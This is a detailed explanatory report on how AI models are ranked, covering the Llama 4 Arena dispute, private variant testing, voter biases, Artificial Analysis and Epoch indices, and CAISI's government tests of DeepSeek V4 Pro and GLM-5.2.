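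Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

Chance could explain the difference between the GPQA Diamond score Meta claimed for Maverick and Epoch AI's own measurement. Maverick's Arena score was misleading for much the same reason as OpenAI's early FrontierMath score for o3. In both cases, one product name covered two systems, and customers could get only the weaker one.

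### The dispute over private testing

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that Arena's own practices favoured a few large companies. For the paper, Shivalika Singh and colleagues analysed about two million battles. Some of them worked at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks.

Singh and colleagues first objected to private testing. Arena let developers enter unreleased models under code names and publish only the score of the version they chose. They name Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. In the most extreme case they found, Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

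Arena replied that every developer may test several variants, and promised to say so explicitly in a future version of its policy. This suggests that the existing rules did not make it clear, so a small developer could have missed the opportunity while Meta tested 27 variants.

The second complaint was that Arena shared its data unequally. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Arena had also stopped showing voters 205 of 243 models, according to The Decoder. Arena corrects its ratings for how often each model appears, so a model gains no points merely from being shown more. But a developer whose models appear more often still sees more of the prompts that voters write. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the developer of an unreleased model could also receive up to 20% of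 the votes on it.

To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. With the largest amount, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard uses prompts from Arena, but an AI judge picks the winner. The experiment is good evidence that the data helps a model with the kind of prompts Arena's users write, but weaker evidence that it improves a model's ranking, because human voters may pick different winners than the AI judge.

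### Choosing the best of several equal variants

Publishing only the best result raises a score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten identical models and each collects 1,000 votes, so that each rating has a standard error of 11 points. Some will be lucky and some unlucky. The highest of ten normally distributed chance errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero:

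expected bias = 1.54 × 11 = 17 points

With 27 variants the factor is about 2.0, and the bias is 22 points. The developer has gained this lead without improving anything.

New votes gradually remove the bias, as Arena argued in its reply. If the chosen model collects another 9,000 votes after its release, the 1,000 votes from the private test make up a tenth of the total, and a bias of 17 points shrinks to less than 2. At the time, however, Arena published a pretested model's score once it had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. If all 2,000 came from the private test, the bias with ten variants would still be about 12 points on launch day, when a ranking attracts the most attention.

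*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a much higher figure. In its simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. For the highest of ten to exceed the average by that much, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. That is six times the chance error after 1,000 votes, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences between the variants. Picking the variant that voters prefer is ordinary product development, and the score is accurate for that variant. The score is misleading if the developer releases a different variant, as Meta did.

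Singh and colleagues also entered several variants in the real Arena, including identical copies of one model, and the copies received different scores. Arena correctly noted that these scores overlapped within their margins of error, but a developer who publishes only the highest score still benefits from such chance differences.

### What voters reward

People often prefer a longer or better-presented answer, whatever its content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how Arena tries to correct for this. They add measures of style to the formula that predicts each vote. For length, the measure is

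(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The program estimates how strongly length sways voters in general and removes that effect from each model's rating. It corrects for headings, bold text and lists in the same way.

Length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably.

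After the correction, the experimental Maverick fell only from second place to fifth. If the correction had accounted for everything that made the experimental version popular, that version should have ranked much closer to the released one, unless the two also differed in substance. The correction did not cover the cheerful tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extended correction that also counts emojis and grades the tone of an answer from very negative to very positive.

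Corrections of this kind can take away credit a model deserved, since an answer may be longer because it explains more. They can also miss flattery, because measuring tone does not reveal whether an answer agrees with a voter's mistaken opinion. Voters who don't know the correct answer may also prefer a confident wrong one. Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between ordinary voters and experts, but that was in early 2024, when models probably made more mistakes that a layperson could spot.

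In 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both effects.

Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed. In 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. The prompts' language, difficulty and subject did not account for the change.

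The ranking of the models was much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that named a winner. Arena's method therefore suits comparisons between models better than judgements about whether a model is good enough. Users' complaints that a product had become worse were right about Claude Code in early 2026, but Chen and colleagues show that people can also become less satisfied with a model that has not changed.

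### How few votes can change the order

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change a ranking's leader. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two changed which of two GPT-4 versions ranked first. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The researchers ran the same check on other rankings, including one of basketball teams.

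| Ranking | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (prompts with images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers from web search) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (80 set questions, expert voters) | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

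This result is less serious than it sounds because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes to remove. Removing two at random would almost never change the ranking. The two versions of GPT-4 were also nearly tied, so swapping them changed little. Small gaps at the top are best ignored. Careless voting can have a larger effect. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved models by up to five places.

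MT-bench's rankings were much harder to change, perhaps because experts judged answers to carefully written questions. It also covered only six models, which makes clear gaps between them more likely.

Dishonest voters can also manipulate the rankings. Arena's main protection is hiding the models' names, but an attacker can often recognise a model from its answers and vote for it every time. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that moving a high-ranked model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 such votes, and moving it by up to four places rarely takes more than 5,000. Models with few votes are easier to move. Raising the lowest-ranked model in the study by four places took 381 votes, compared with 3,127 for the model in fifth place.

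The attacker has to take part in many more battles than this. If Arena drew evenly from 100 models, each would appear in only one battle out of 50. The extra battles give Arena a chance to notice the attack. New models appear more often, so an attacker needs fewer battles to target them just when their rank attracts the most interest.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that people can also manipulate rankings of this type to help a favourite model, by choosing which models to enter or which prompts to ask. The paper used fewer votes than the full Arena ranking and assumed that attackers can identify the models, so an attack on the live site would probably take more effort.

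Arena has added several defences. In July 2025, it improved its filters for repeated prompts, which remove about 10% of votes, and for prompts that ask a model who it is, which account for less than 4%. Since September 2025, it has also discarded votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. An attacker who votes honestly most of the time would be harder to detect.

### Arena in late 2026

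*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* gives Arena's rules as of October 2026. Developers may still test several unreleased variants under code names and withdraw any of them at any time, and Arena reports the results to them privately. If a developer releases one of these models, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This rule, introduced in September 2025, directly addresses the bias from choosing a variant that scored well by luck, provided that readers notice the label.

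The rules also cover what happened with Llama 4. A developer can have a score published shortly before the public release only if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must then release the model within two weeks. If the released model turns out to differ from the tested one, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it has tested the public version.

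Other criticisms still apply. According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues asked Arena to keep every tested variant visible, limit the number of variants per developer, show models to users more evenly and document removals. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, but its rules set no fixed limit on variants and don't require it to publish the scores of rejected ones. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether a new leader was its developer's only candidate or the best of thirty, and can't calculate how much of its first score is due to luck. Arena also still gives developers conversations from their private tests, so a company that tests more variants can learn more about voters' tastes.

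The developers with the most to gain from the ranking also buy Arena's evaluations. In *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, the investment research firm Sacra counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models and warns that even the appearance of influence could damage trust in the ranking. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of the calculation, but they can't check the private tests that come before it.

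Arena has also begun to measure more than preferences. In June 2026, it launched a ranking of agents based on what happens during real tasks, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to ask again. These measures have problems too. One of them, steerability, at first recorded only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so models earned nothing for being right the first time and had more chances to score if they made more mistakes. Arena changed the formula in September. It had also added a separate ranking in July, in which AI models trained on past votes replace the voters.

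A developer's tuning of its model partly determines how well votes agree with tests that have correct answers. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of 101 at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. On Arena, the experimental version ranked well above that and the released version well below. The two lists contain different models, so the ranks are only roughly comparable. But tuning for conversation moved Maverick by about 30 places on Arena, and a reader who knew only its Arena rank could have greatly over- or underestimated how well it solves problems.

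## Artificial Analysis: one index from many tests

Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models and sells research about them. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests into a single score out of 100. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65. An older model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 64.9 in June, but by November the firm had replaced or revised every test in the index, so the two scores can't show how much Anthropic's models improved in between.

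### Nine tests in four categories

Artificial Analysis publishes its procedure, including many of its prompts. Version 5.0.1 of the index, in use since November 2026, weights four categories equally.

| Category | Test | Tasks | Runs | Weight | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: office projects with many source files | 91 | 1 | 15% | Panels of three AI judges |
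| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA: workflows across business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% | Program |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf: questions about long documents | 100 | 5 | 5% | One AI judge |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0: changes to open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% | Program and one AI judge |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0: jobs at a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% | Program |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: research workflows | 70 | 3 | 15% | Program |
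| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset: physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% | Program |
| General | AA-Omniscience: factual questions | 3,000 | 1 | 15% | One AI judge |
| General | HLE-Diamond: very hard exam questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | One AI judge |

Some tasks affect the total much more than others. Solving one more CritPt problem in all five runs raises a model's total by a quarter of a point, as much as 25 more correct answers on HLE-Diamond would.

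The firm sets the temperature to 0 for models that answer directly and to 0.6 for models that reason first, unless the developer recommends another value. Reasoning models may use as many tokens as their developer allows, while other models may use up to 16,384. The firm repeats a failed API request up to 30 times, and its staff review any question that fails every time. It does not publish results that persistent failures have distorted. Epoch AI, by contrast, counted such failures as wrong answers when it tested Gemini 3 Pro on FrontierMath.

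Developers' recommendations matter less on the agent tests. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode in its own open-source harness, Stirrup, and both Terminal-Bench tests in another shared harness, mini-swe-agent. Mini-swe-agent never summarises the history of a run, although OpenAI trains its models to work with summaries. A shared harness lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by at least 36 points. The effect on Terminal-Bench is probably much smaller, because mini-swe-agent keeps the full transcript in the model's context.

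### How one test moves the total

Eight of the tests produce percentages, which the firm multiplies by their weights and adds up. AA-Briefcase instead produces a rating on the Elo scale, similar to Arena's, based partly on comparisons between two models' work. The firm converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Ratings below 500 count as 0 and ratings above 2,500 as 1. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a rating of 1,694, which was 122 more than Fable 5's. The firm has since changed how it calculates the ratings, but they can still illustrate the arithmetic. At the current weight of 15%, the two models would earn

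Fable 5.1: 15 × (1694 − 500) / 2000 = 8.96 points

Fable 5: 15 × (1572 − 500) / 2000 = 8.04 points

The newer model gains 0.92 points. It would have to solve 6 percentage points more of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, which has the same weight, to gain as much from that test. The firm chose the divisor of 2,000, and a divisor of 4,000 would have halved the gain. A test's influence therefore depends on how far apart the models' scores are, as well as on the weight printed in the table.

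AA-Omniscience enters the index in two parts. Accuracy has a weight of 10%. The other 5% depends on how often a model gives an answer when it doesn't know the correct one, which the firm calls the hallucination rate. Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. At the current weights, the change in the total would be

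10 × (0.672 − 0.654) − 5 × (0.726 − 0.636) = 0.18 − 0.45 = −0.27 points

The two changes cancelled out on the firm's separate Omniscience score, so the same answers can leave a model level on one of the firm's scales and slightly behind on another.

In January 2026, the firm estimated the index's 95% confidence interval at less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeats with certain models, according to VentureBeat. Those repeats show only how much scores vary when a model answers the same questions again. Several of the current tests have so few tasks that the choice of questions adds more uncertainty than this. In a rough calculation for the eight tests other than AA-Briefcase, treating the tasks as a sample of all similar tasks, the standard error could be as large as 1.5 points, which would give a 95% range of about 3 points in each direction. Comparisons between models are more precise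 because all models face the same tasks.

### One model's score in successive versions

Artificial Analysis released nine versions of the index in 2026, four of them in September. The table tracks four models and matches each figure to the version in use when the figure was published.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
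| 9 June | 4.0 | 64.9 | | | |
| 16 June | 4.1 | 60 | | | |
| 17 July | 4.1 | 60 | | | 59 |
| 1 September | 4.1.1 | 62 | 66 | 63 | 61 |
| Later in September | 4.3 | 50 | 53 | 51 | 47 |

Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the index at launch and 60 a week later. During that week the firm introduced harder versions of three tests, dropped a fourth because leading models all did well on it, and changed how the tests were weighted. The score was still 60 in July.

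The increase to 62 by September followed an August update that replaced the AI judges on three tests and corrected the marking of a fourth. Fable 5's score on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests with a new judge, rose from 53% in June to 55.5% by September. The new judge may have accepted answers that the old one rejected, or the firm may have run the model again.

Version 4.2 replaced GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark on which Epoch AI had checked eight developers' claims, because it had become too easy for leading models. This change and the new tests in version 4.3 together lowered the scores of all four models in the table by 12 to 14 points within the month. Their order stayed the same, so the ranking was much more stable than the scores. However, GPT-6 Astra, which had been behind Fable 5.1 on version 4.2, tied it for first place at 53 on version 4.3.

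Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who republishes the scores, stores the date with each set for this reason. He warns that score differences between versions of the index can come from the tests as well as the models. Comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 would require scores for both models on the same version. On their own, the 64.9 from version 4.0 and the 65 from version 5 could mean either that the model stalled or that a much better model took harder tests.

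### AI judges

Four tests, which together make up 45% of the index, each have an OpenAI model as their only AI judge. GPT-5.6 Luna judges three of them, and GPT-6 Luna judges FrontierCode. If a judge favours answers that resemble its own, OpenAI's models could benefit.

The risk varies between tests. On AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, the judge compares a short answer with a key, which leaves little room for subjective judgment. On GDP.pdf, it checks a longer answer against expert criteria without access to the document or the model's name. FrontierCode combines the judge's verdicts with automatic tests, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero.

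For AA-Briefcase, where a judge decides which of two reports has the better analysis or looks more professional, the firm uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce such favouritism. Each item on the marking list always goes to the same one of the three, so every model has the same judge on that item. This makes comparisons fairer but does not remove a bias that all three judges share. In Epoch AI's November test on its own research work, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

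In August, Artificial Analysis changed its judge to GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its strong agreement with human markers. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in September. The same update also corrected a test, which may explain some of the gain.

### Business ties

Artificial Analysis offers AI laboratories and other companies subscriptions starting at $3,000 a quarter. According to the firm's sales material, one of its services helps developers launch a model with "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation". A developer can therefore pay for services from the company that ranks its models.

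The firm also tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before their release, and it helped Google DeepMind launch a benchmark in November 2026. Early access lets it publish a score on launch day, when interest is greatest, but a developer could withdraw that access after an unwelcome result. The computer scientist Andrew Ng is an investor in the firm, as his education company DeepLearning.AI discloses in *Benchmarking Costs Climb* (2025).

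None of this shows that a client has received a better score. Published prompts and weights make it hard to favour one model secretly, and outsiders can rerun the public tests. The firm has more freedom to choose which tests to include and when to change them. Its September changes did not help Anthropic, the developer it had just worked for, which went from sole first place to a tie with OpenAI.

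Outsiders can check less of the index than before. To make it harder for developers to train for the tests, Artificial Analysis raised the share of the index's weight based on private questions or answers from 20% to 40% in version 4.2, and then to 45% in version 4.3. This is a sensible defence against contamination, but it requires readers to trust the firm more. AA-Briefcase, for example, is a private test that the firm designed, runs and marks itself.

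Following developers' recommended settings also gives developers some influence over their models' scores. A developer knows which temperature suits its model, so a tester who ignores the advice may underestimate the model. But a developer can also look for the settings that score best on well-known tests and recommend those. Artificial Analysis limits this influence by accepting advice on only a few settings.

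### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built its own index by collecting scores from many benchmarks, rather than running a fixed set of tests on every model. It then fits a statistical model, based on item response theory, that estimates how hard each benchmark is and how able each AI model is. The AI models can have scores on different benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses scores reported by developers for the remaining 14. Most of those 14 are older tests such as GSM8K and MMLU, so they probably matter little for the newest models, but part of the index for older models depends on scores the developers reported.

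Epoch adjusts the scores for lucky guesses and for known errors in the questions:

adjusted score = (score − guessing score) / (highest possible score − guessing score)

On GPQA Diamond, random guessing earns 25%, so a score of 85% becomes (85 − 25) / 75 = 80%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its easier set. Epoch therefore treats 57% as the maximum, and a score of 40% becomes 70%. This correction assumes that no model can get credit for a faulty problem.

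When a model has several results on one benchmark, for example from different reasoning efforts or hosting companies, Epoch keeps the highest. This avoids penalising a model for a faulty host. But a popular model that people test more often has more chances of a lucky result, which is also how a developer gained from entering several variants on Arena.

A single score can also hide opposite strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. When Epoch used only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

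### How separate indices can share errors

Two organisations that reach the same ranking seem to confirm each other. They do so only to the extent that their errors are independent. If each of two indices has a standard error σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the standard error of their average is

σ × √( (1 + ρ) / 2 )

Averaging the two indexes reduces the error to 0.71σ if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.95σ if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In that case, the second index adds little accuracy.

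Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI both use versions of Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode and Humanity's Last Exam. A faulty answer key, or training on the public questions, could skew both indices in the same direction. Many of the scores also come from the same public APIs, so a filter or server fault that worsens a model's answers can affect both.

GDPval, a set of work tasks published by OpenAI, illustrates the risk. Epoch's index includes it, and a version of it made up 20% of Artificial Analysis's index in June, before Artificial Analysis dropped it in October. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, tested five models on the public tasks and on its own unpublished extension. Fable 5 scored lowest on the public tasks (78.6%) and highest on the unpublished ones (65.3%). Gemini 3.7 Flash had the largest drop, from 85.2% to 57.8%.

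Harder tasks would explain a general drop in scores, but they less easily explain a complete change at the top of the ranking. Some developers may have trained their models on the public tasks or on similar ones. If so, any index that includes the public tasks will overrate those models. However, Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that private tasks are needed, and the marking method also affects rankings. In June, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its own version of GDPval, which uses the public tasks but compares the models' work in pairs.

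### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tried to measure directly how useful AI is at work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tested whether AI could take over some of his tasks, and it failed all of them. Epoch later expanded his experiment into a test of AI models on its staff's regular tasks. A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch could safely hand it over to AI.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, 17 percentage points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models nearly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong reports that two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings.

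A month earlier, Hong and colleagues had found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that requires judgement. Fable 5.1, for instance, produced an overcrowded chart even when given many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Most benchmarks consist of clearly defined tasks because those are easier to mark, so a benchmark index could miss much of how two models differ at office work.

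The 17-point gap probably depends on a small number of tasks. The October test had five categories, so if each counted equally, a model that failed one completely would lose 20 points. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered, as it did with a basic chart-making task that it now partly automates. The remaining tasks are harder, so a later average can fall even if the models have improved.

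Another test of practical work had a different winner. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they found it weak at software engineering. Their 206 tasks cover eleven fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They chose these fields because they expect AI to have the greatest impact there, whereas Epoch based its tasks on the work of a small research organisation. Both rankings can be right, and an employer would learn more from results on the tasks closest to its own work than from either average.

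### What testing costs

In early 2025, Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 testing OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks and $109 testing GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. Testing 12 reasoning models cost about $5,200 in total. By June 2026, running just one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, on Fable 5 cost about $2,200.

The latest tests cost far more because agents work for longer and reread much of their material at every step. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports from the firm's data that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in November. The model wrote 275 million tokens, which would cost $11,000 at the list price of $40 per million, but the full bill was higher because it also included input. In June, the firm defined cost per task as the total cost divided by the number of tasks. If it still does and counts each of the roughly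 5,200 tasks once, the whole run cost well over $100,000.

Costs per task, like scores, are not comparable between versions. In September, Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on version 4.1.1 and $7.63 on version 4.3. GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score on version 4.3 for $3.26 per task. Small testers can still afford to test cheap models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, cost $0.04 per task in June.

High prices mainly exclude startups and university groups, which are among the testers with the fewest commercial ties to developers. To test the strongest models, they may have to accept money or free credits from the companies involved, as Epoch did from xAI and OpenRouter. They can also use fewer questions, which increases the standard error, or choose a lower reasoning effort. On version 4.1.1, Fable 5.1's output tokens cost $7,200 at maximum effort, and it scored 66. At low effort they cost about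 $650, and it scored 58, so a university with a small budget could have run the same tests correctly and reported a score eight points lower.

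## DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2: government tests on downloaded weights

Governments also test models, and they can download open-weight ones without asking the developer. In 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, ran two Chinese open-weight models on its own servers. CAISI (2026) estimated that the first, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the best American models. By CAISI's reading, the developer's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The estimates differ mainly because they use different tests.

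### How CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro

According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April under the MIT licence, which places few limits on how people use a model. CAISI published its test results on 1 May. It ran the weights on Nvidia H200 and B200 processors at maximum reasoning effort, with DeepSeek's recommended temperature, context length, token limit and system prompt. It also followed DeepSeek's advice on preserving the model's private reasoning, which ARC Prize's standard harness had discarded after every move.

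To rule out faults in its own set-up, CAISI repeated GPQA Diamond and reproduced DeepSeek's published score. That benchmark requires no tool calls, so it could not reveal faults in how the agent tests handled them. But V4 scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, which requires many tool calls, so a serious fault in the agent tests is unlikely.

On the agent tests, every model worked in the same simple harness and had the same budget, which CAISI counts in weighted tokens:

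weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input has a low weight because an agent rereads most of its material at every step. Each model could use up to 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and 1 million on the other two agent benchmarks. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. Giving every model the same limit also favours those that need fewer tokens to finish a task.

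### The same model on nine benchmarks

CAISI reported these scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics contest | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics contest | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| FrontierScience | Advanced science problems | 74 | 72 | 79 |
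| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software faults | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (unpublished) | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security challenges | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the first six benchmarks and was at most 5 points behind on the other two. On PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which DeepSeek's report featured, it trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points and GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39. CAISI's scores on the first six alone would put V4 level with Opus 4.6, which was released about two months before V4, and DeepSeek's own figures seem to put it there too. So the way CAISI ran the model can't explain much of the disagreement.

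Chance can't explain the 34-point gap on PortBench either. CAISI's standard errors are 5.4 points for V4 and 2.6 for GPT-5.5, so the gap is nearly six times the standard error of the difference.

Contamination could explain the pattern, since DeepSeek could have trained V4 on public questions, or on similar ones, but not on the unpublished PortBench tasks. However, V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by the most on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which draws its challenges from a public platform. V4 may instead be weaker at the skills these three benchmarks require. The mathematics contests also could not show a large gap, since all three models scored above 90%.

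Two of the low scores come with caveats. CAISI ran V4 on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averaged over tasks, while ARC Prize combines the results differently. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* gives ARC Prize's official score for Opus 4.6 as about 69%, compared with CAISI's 63%.

DeepSeek's own claim was also more modest than the two-month figure suggests. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), DeepSeek's technical paper puts V4 about "3 to 6 months" behind the frontier and compares it with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's estimate of the gap is two to five months longer than DeepSeek's.

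### Item response theory

To turn many benchmarks into one rating, CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Psychologists developed it for exams. In CAISI's version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its probability p of solving the task is 50%. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded results, which for this report came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The formula is like Arena's, with a task in place of the second model.

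The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). For two models on the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds. It rates GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 at 800:

ratio of odds = 10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 = 14

If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves the task about 93% of the time. The same difference in rating produces very different gaps in success rate on easier and harder tasks.

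| V4 solves the task | GPT-5.5 should solve it | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 61% | 51 |
| 50% of the time | 93% | 43 |
| 90% of the time | 99% | 9 |

A developer that reports mostly easy benchmarks can therefore make its model look nearly equal even if every score is accurate. These predictions apply to single tasks. The gap between average benchmark scores is usually smaller, because benchmarks include tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither can.

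CAISI converts the ratings to a lag by estimating how long ago the best American models were at V4's level. The closest match is GPT-5, released in August 2025. In the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the top American rating rose by about 460 points, or 54 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's 95% margin for V4, 28 points either way, is about half a month. That margin doesn't cover the choice of benchmarks, which matters much more, since V4's rating would be about 200 points higher if it were level with Opus 4.6.

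The weighting affects the rating too. CAISI gives each of five subject areas equal weight and divides it equally among the benchmarks in that area. V4 did worst on three of the nine benchmarks in the table. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only security test, and PortBench is one of two software engineering tests, along with SWE-bench Verified. Together, these three would carry half the weight. The full calculation also includes older benchmarks, which change these shares somewhat.

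The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. V4 fits this assumption poorly, since it beats Opus 4.6 on mathematics contests but falls far behind it on PortBench. CAISI also treats every task as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) instead multiplies (θ − δ) by a second value for each task, called discrimination. In that paper, many tasks with low discrimination had wrong answer labels. Estimating discrimination gives such tasks less influence than they have in CAISI's simpler version. CAISI chose the simpler version because it predicts results well.

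### GLM-5.2: a prompt and a number format

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. It performed like GPT-5.2, which was six months older, overall, and like Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on security tasks.

Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, a gap of more than three standard errors. GLM-5.2 also trailed on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, scoring 75% to Opus 4.8's 87%, so the use of a private benchmark can't fully explain CAISI's lower estimate. On GPQA Diamond, both models scored about 91%.

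For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 finished less than 2 points behind GPT-5.5 on all three contests, a smaller difference than the prompt made. With a generic prompt, CAISI could have reported a clear deficit in mathematics that was caused by the test set-up. However, if the other models ran without a prompt tuned to them, GLM-5.2 had a small advantage.

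CAISI also had to choose a number format. Z.ai publishes the parameters in a 16-bit format and in a compressed 8-bit format called FP8, which needs about half the memory but stores each number less precisely. CAISI ran the FP8 version because Z.ai appears to serve it to its own customers. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 to verify that the compression had not significantly reduced performance. Small errors could still accumulate in long agent tasks, which neither test includes.

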